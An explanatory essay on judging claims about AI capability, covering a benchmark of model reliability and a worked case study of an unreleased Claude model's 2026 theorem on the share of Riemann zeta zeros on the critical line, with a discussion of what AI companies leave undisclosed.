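The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three variants that have different names, order or layout. An original qualified only if at least three of four people solved it and at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The researchers then ran every model six times on every question, without tools.

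The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. The main score, which is much stricter, estimates how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent on that score.

| Model | One try | One question right four times | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
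| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The middle column shows that Astra, one of the best models, gets nearly every question either right every time or wrong every time. If its errors were random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70 percent of the time. Consistent errors are easier to discover in advance, but retrying doesn't fix them, even with a perfect checker. Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, is much less predictable, and many of its failures would disappear on a second try.

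Errors in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. Fable 5.2 made no errors in 83 percent of the mathematical and algorithmic question families, but in only 62 percent of the visual ones. People, by contrast, did best on the visual questions. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. How easy a question is for people is therefore a poor guide to how easy it is for a model, at least among questions chosen because models got them wrong. Inferring that a model can count mugs because it can produce a hard proof assumes that its abilities follow the human pattern.

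The capabilities index doesn't capture this difference well either. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 share first place on it, but on these questions Astra came first and Fable 5.2 came ninth.

The results don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. Individual people answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Nobody measured how often a person would get 16 right in a row. The questions also exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers looked for ones that models got wrong. The weaknesses are shrinking quickly, too. Fable's strict score rose by 24 percentage points between versions 5.1 and 5.2.

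### The dispute over checkable work

In an email that Marcus published after OpenAI's unit distance result in May, Cal Newport argued that the company's most impressive results come from mathematics and programming because language models are well suited to them. He compared OpenAI to a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight. If the model were brilliant in a more general way, he wrote, OpenAI would show it solving problems that directly make or save companies money. Marcus complained about the missing failure rate and added that nobody outside OpenAI knew how it had trained the model or how the model performed on other benchmarks.

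On one view, a proof shows how far AI can get where a program can check the answers, and AI should be expected to achieve much less in law or management. The opposing view is that general-purpose models did the mathematics, as OpenAI said of the unit distance result. Newport thought the main technical advance was that the model had managed without the intricate scaffolds of earlier mathematical systems.

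Events since May have answered some of Marcus's objections. An internal version of Astra produced the ten results that OpenAI announced in August, and Astra is now a product that anyone can test. OpenAI attributes Astra to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and reports leading results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and professional work. Marcus's complaint still applies to the unreleased model behind the October papers, because outsiders can't measure its other abilities.

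The two views conflict less than they seem to. "General-purpose" describes what people can use a model for, not how it learned each skill. A model that can both draft contracts and prove theorems may have had far more practice at theorems, because a program could check its proofs. There is no known public breakdown of how much of Astra's reinforcement learning used mathematics, so the label isn't enough to tell how much of its skill would carry over to other work.

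Newport's commercial argument is weaker than it looks. A company can publish a theorem for anyone to check, but people can't check good management advice in the same way, so the company would have reason to advertise theorems even if its model were equally good at both. Because of this selection effect, the lack of equally famous results in other fields is poor evidence that the model can't produce them.

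There is also evidence that models can learn to meet standards that no program checks. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, with one submission each and proofs in ordinary language. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the problems were too easy to reveal new mathematical abilities, but found the models' reliability interesting. Human judges can recognise a valid proof, as they can recognise good work in many other fields, and the models met their standard without any logical gaps. The models may have discarded bad drafts before submitting, but to do so they would have needed to recognise which drafts were bad.

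Models can also be weak at work that is easy to check. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, from chip design to law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, where automatic tests catch many mistakes. A checker makes it easier to train a model and to find its successes, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will be good at the work.

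Epoch AI suggests that a more direct test of whether ability carries over would be to give models an unusual task that was not in their training data and see whether their scores match what the general factor predicts. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

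## A worked judgement: the zeta-function result of August 2026

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. During the attempt, however, an unreleased research version of the model had proved that at least 67.2 percent of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann thought all of them do. The previous proven minimum was 41.6 percent.

The zeta-function result is a good case for practising the whole judgement because Anthropic disclosed much more than usual about how it came about, and enough has happened since August to show which conclusions were sound.

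### What Claude proved

The zeta function takes complex numbers, which can be pictured as points in a plane, with the real part as the horizontal position and the imaginary part as the height. Its nontrivial zeros all lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and the line in the Riemann hypothesis runs up the middle of the strip, at 1/2. There are infinitely many zeros, so mathematicians count those up to a certain height, work out what share is on the line, and ask how low that share can be as the height grows.

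Claude's paper, *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (2026), recounts how slowly the proven share of zeros on the critical line had risen. Selberg proved in 1942 that this share is positive. Levinson reached one third in 1974, Conrey passed two fifths in 1989, and the record had stood at five twelfths since 2020. Every improvement after 1974 refined Levinson's method.

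Claude started from a different line of work. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery showed that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, at least two thirds of the zeros are simple, meaning that each occurs only once. In recent years several mathematicians have made explicit that part of his argument, a calculation with prime numbers, doesn't need the hypothesis. Two of them, Daniel Goldston and Ade Irma Suriajaya, asked in print what would follow if someone could remove the hypothesis from the rest.

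Claude removed it with linear algebra. It built a large matrix, a square table of numbers, from the zeros, and used the calculation with primes to work out how many positive eigenvalues the matrix must have. (Eigenvalues measure how a matrix stretches space in particular directions.) For every 100 zeros there are at least 75 positive eigenvalues, ignoring small errors. A zero on the line accounts for at most one of them. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, and a whole pair also accounts for at most one. If s zeros are on the line and there are p pairs off it, then:

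s + p ≥ 75 and s + 2p ≤ 100

So p can't be more than 25, and s must be at least 50. This short argument put at least half of all zeros on the line, which already beat the record. A sharper inequality then raised the figure to two thirds, and a better choice of matrix raised it to 67.2 percent.

The theorem leaves open whether the remaining zeros lie on the line. It also isn't two thirds of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. As Howlett explains in *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math*, even a figure of 100 percent would allow a few of the infinitely many zeros to lie off the line.

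The result is secure. It has a Lean proof that uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Two mathematicians at Anthropic, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, studied the argument, and Goldston and Brian Conrey, whose work it extends or overtakes, read the paper on short notice. By October, Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine had confirmed the result by a more intuitive method and gone further, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*.

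### The two sessions

Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. In the first session Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of programs. Anthropic puts the output of the two sessions at 31 million tokens.

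An appendix to Claude's paper describes how the model discarded bad ideas. In the second session, it first started 23 agents, each with a different approach. Each agent had to name the first step it couldn't justify and test its method on functions that resemble the zeta function but for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is false. A method that also "proves" the hypothesis for those functions must contain a mistake. Most approaches failed this test or ran into a known obstacle.

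An agent found the theorem while looking for an upper limit on the number of negative eigenvalues. The limit was useless, but the agent noticed that counting the positive eigenvalues seemed to put half the zeros on the critical line. Claude's first reaction was "my prior is that it's wrong". It asked three copies of the model to review the argument without seeing each other's work, and told each to look for a different flaw. After ten such checks, it concluded that the argument needed a human specialist.

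The 650 failed ideas shouldn't count against Claude, because it rejected them itself. When Sumner urged it to believe in itself, it replied that it would not report the hypothesis as solved without a proof that survived review. A user would have received one correct theorem and an honest report of failure. Anthropic chose to publish these transcripts, so they may show the model at its best, but they are still evidence of how it handles failure.

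Even for this one result, the number of attempts depends on which sessions are counted. The paper attributes the theorem to "a single interactive session", which would be one success in one attempt, but Anthropic's announcement includes the failed session before it, making it one success in two.

Sumner's messages were mostly variants of "keep going", and anybody could have sent them. They may still have mattered, since Anthropic thinks they helped Claude overcome its scepticism, and without the decision to start again there would have been only a failed session. When the figure stood at one half, Sumner also asked whether it could go higher, which was a useful question but contained no mathematics. A fresh agent then found the inequality that gave two thirds.

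Claude credits Goldston, Suriajaya and two co-authors with "every analytic ingredient the argument uses". Its own contribution was the linear algebra that combined those ingredients. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Howlett that the problem had needed a real new idea and that Claude seemed to have provided one. The result is therefore good evidence that the model can find a missing step that specialists had looked for, but weaker evidence that it could have developed the surrounding theory.

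### What Anthropic did not report

Anthropic did not say how many other famous problems its staff had given this model, how many employees had tried the Riemann hypothesis, or how many sessions they had run. If fifty employees had set fifty challenges that month, the public would probably still have heard about this one, but readers naturally imagine a single attempt because the announcement begins with one employee and one challenge.

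The announcement may also reflect selection, because Claude did not do what Sumner asked. A test with a fixed task would have recorded a failure. Anthropic could announce a success because a by-product turned out to be important, and many other by-products would also have been worth announcing. Suppose 20 records in this part of number theory were each worth announcing, and an attempt had an independent 2 percent chance of breaking each one. The chance of breaking at least one would be 33 percent. Yudkowsky later defended the November proof on the grounds that people had named the problem decades in advance. That defence does not apply here, because Claude failed at the problem they had named.

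Bayes' rule shows how much the missing numbers matter. An effort like Sumner's, with both of its sessions, counts here as one attempt. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a weak system gets a result this important in 1 percent of attempts at famous problems, and a strong one in 30 percent. The last column is for a reader who initially thought the two systems equally likely and has learned only that at least one of N attempts succeeded.

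| Attempts (N) | Weak system succeeds at least once | Strong system succeeds at least once | Odds in favour of the strong system | Reader's new probability that it is strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 30% | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 97% | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | almost 100% | about 1.6 to 1 | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 1 to 1 | 50% |

The August result was strong evidence of a strong system if Sumner's was the only attempt, but no evidence of one if it was one of 1,000 attempts. A reader who thinks all four values of N are equally likely gets odds of only 1.9 to 1 in favour of a strong system.

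The failure that Anthropic disclosed makes little difference. If the two sessions count as separate attempts, with the same rates, and there were no others, one success and one failure favour the strong system by 21 to 1 instead of 30 to 1.

Cost doesn't settle the question. At the very rough prices that Leech and colleagues used for OpenAI's October results, 31 million tokens would cost about $1,500 to $3,100. A thousand attempts would cost about $1.5 million to $3.1 million, which a large AI company can afford.

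Whatever the number of attempts was, the theorem still shows that the model has some ability.

### Three versions of the claim

In August 2026 the evidence supported roughly this:

> An unreleased version of Claude has found and proved an important new theorem in number theory with almost no mathematical help from people. It was able to run programs, search the literature and manage copies of itself. The model can do some original research in number theory, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how often it succeeds.

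The theorem shows something about Claude's ability, even though most of the ideas were other people's. Those people had published the question because they couldn't answer it. Luck may have decided which of the 23 lines of attack led somewhere, but it can't explain how Claude recognised a promising accident, tried to refute it, and turned it into a proof.

A bolder claim would be that Claude can now make mathematical breakthroughs on request. That implies a high success rate, which the announcement doesn't establish, and the request in this case was for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic claimed more modestly that the result was an example of rapid progress in AI models' mathematics. Even that claim needs a comparison with earlier models, and the announcement includes no test of an older Claude model with the same prompts.

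Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that the result was further evidence that AI can do interesting research, not just solve the problems people give it. Nobody had asked Claude about the share of zeros on the line, so it had to see for itself that the question was worth pursuing. This supports Sutherland's view, though it also makes the success rate hard to estimate.

### What happened in the next 102 days

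In August Maynard saw "no pathway" from approaches like Claude's to the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic didn't expect one either. On October 6 OpenAI released its proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in the critical strip with a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The proof excludes zeros from a quarter of the strip, where mathematicians had previously been able to exclude them only from a narrowing sliver. On November 20 Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis.

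| | August 10 | October 6 | November 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | At least 67.2% of zeros are on the line | No zeros have a real part above 7/8 | All nontrivial zeros are on the line |
| Model | Unreleased Claude | Unreleased OpenAI model | Internal Claude model |
| Human guidance | Encouragement from a non-mathematician | Not known; outside OpenAI's standard procedure | Months of work by a number theorist |
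| First published form | Paper and Lean proof | 199-page paper and Lean proof | Lean proof only |
| Failed attempts disclosed | One session | No figure known for this theorem | No figure known |

Maynard seems to have been right about the method. Maier traces the November argument to Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Claude took a different approach in August. But anyone who took "no pathway" to mean that AI was far from the Riemann hypothesis was proved wrong within four months.

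Dismissing the August theorem as a fluke would have been a worse mistake. If it had been a fluke, the next major result about these zeros should have taken a long time, yet two larger ones arrived within 102 days, from two companies. A reader who dismissed it could correctly point out that Anthropic hadn't disclosed the number of attempts, but this showed only that the success rate was unknown, and it could have been high. The later results don't contradict that more limited conclusion.

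The later proofs don't supply the missing number for August, because Anthropic could have made one attempt or hundreds that summer, and its models may have improved by November. The November proof is also weaker evidence than its fame suggests of what Claude can do alone. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea and admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. But he also spent months steering the work, and Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes him as the proof's human author, who can help other people digest it. The August theorem is much smaller, but it is better evidence of what Claude can do without an expert, because the model's only guide was a non-mathematician.

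The size of the November proof isn't a good measure of ability either. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, cut it from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the short version proves the same five theorems and that six checkers accepted it.

All three results concern the zeros of one family of functions, and Lean can check all three. Together they are compelling evidence that AI is now strong in this part of mathematics. They are little evidence of how well AI does work that no program can check, and Claude models released in the same months did poorly at open-ended AI research and professional tax assignments.

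### What an announcement should disclose

Maynard praised Anthropic's August announcement for its restraint and for crediting earlier work. Anthropic also published detailed transcripts, whereas Leech and colleagues found that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with their prompts. For outsiders to judge what a result shows about a model, a company would need to disclose:

- the task as someone first set it, and whether the announced result was the goal or a by-product
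- the other problems that the company gave the model over the same period, and what happened on each
- how many people, teams and models tried this problem, and in how many sessions
- the total computing cost, failed sessions included
- every prompt, with any mathematical hints marked
- the ideas that came from earlier papers
- how often the system presented a wrong answer as finished, and who or what caught the mistake
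- how older and publicly available models did with the same prompts and budget
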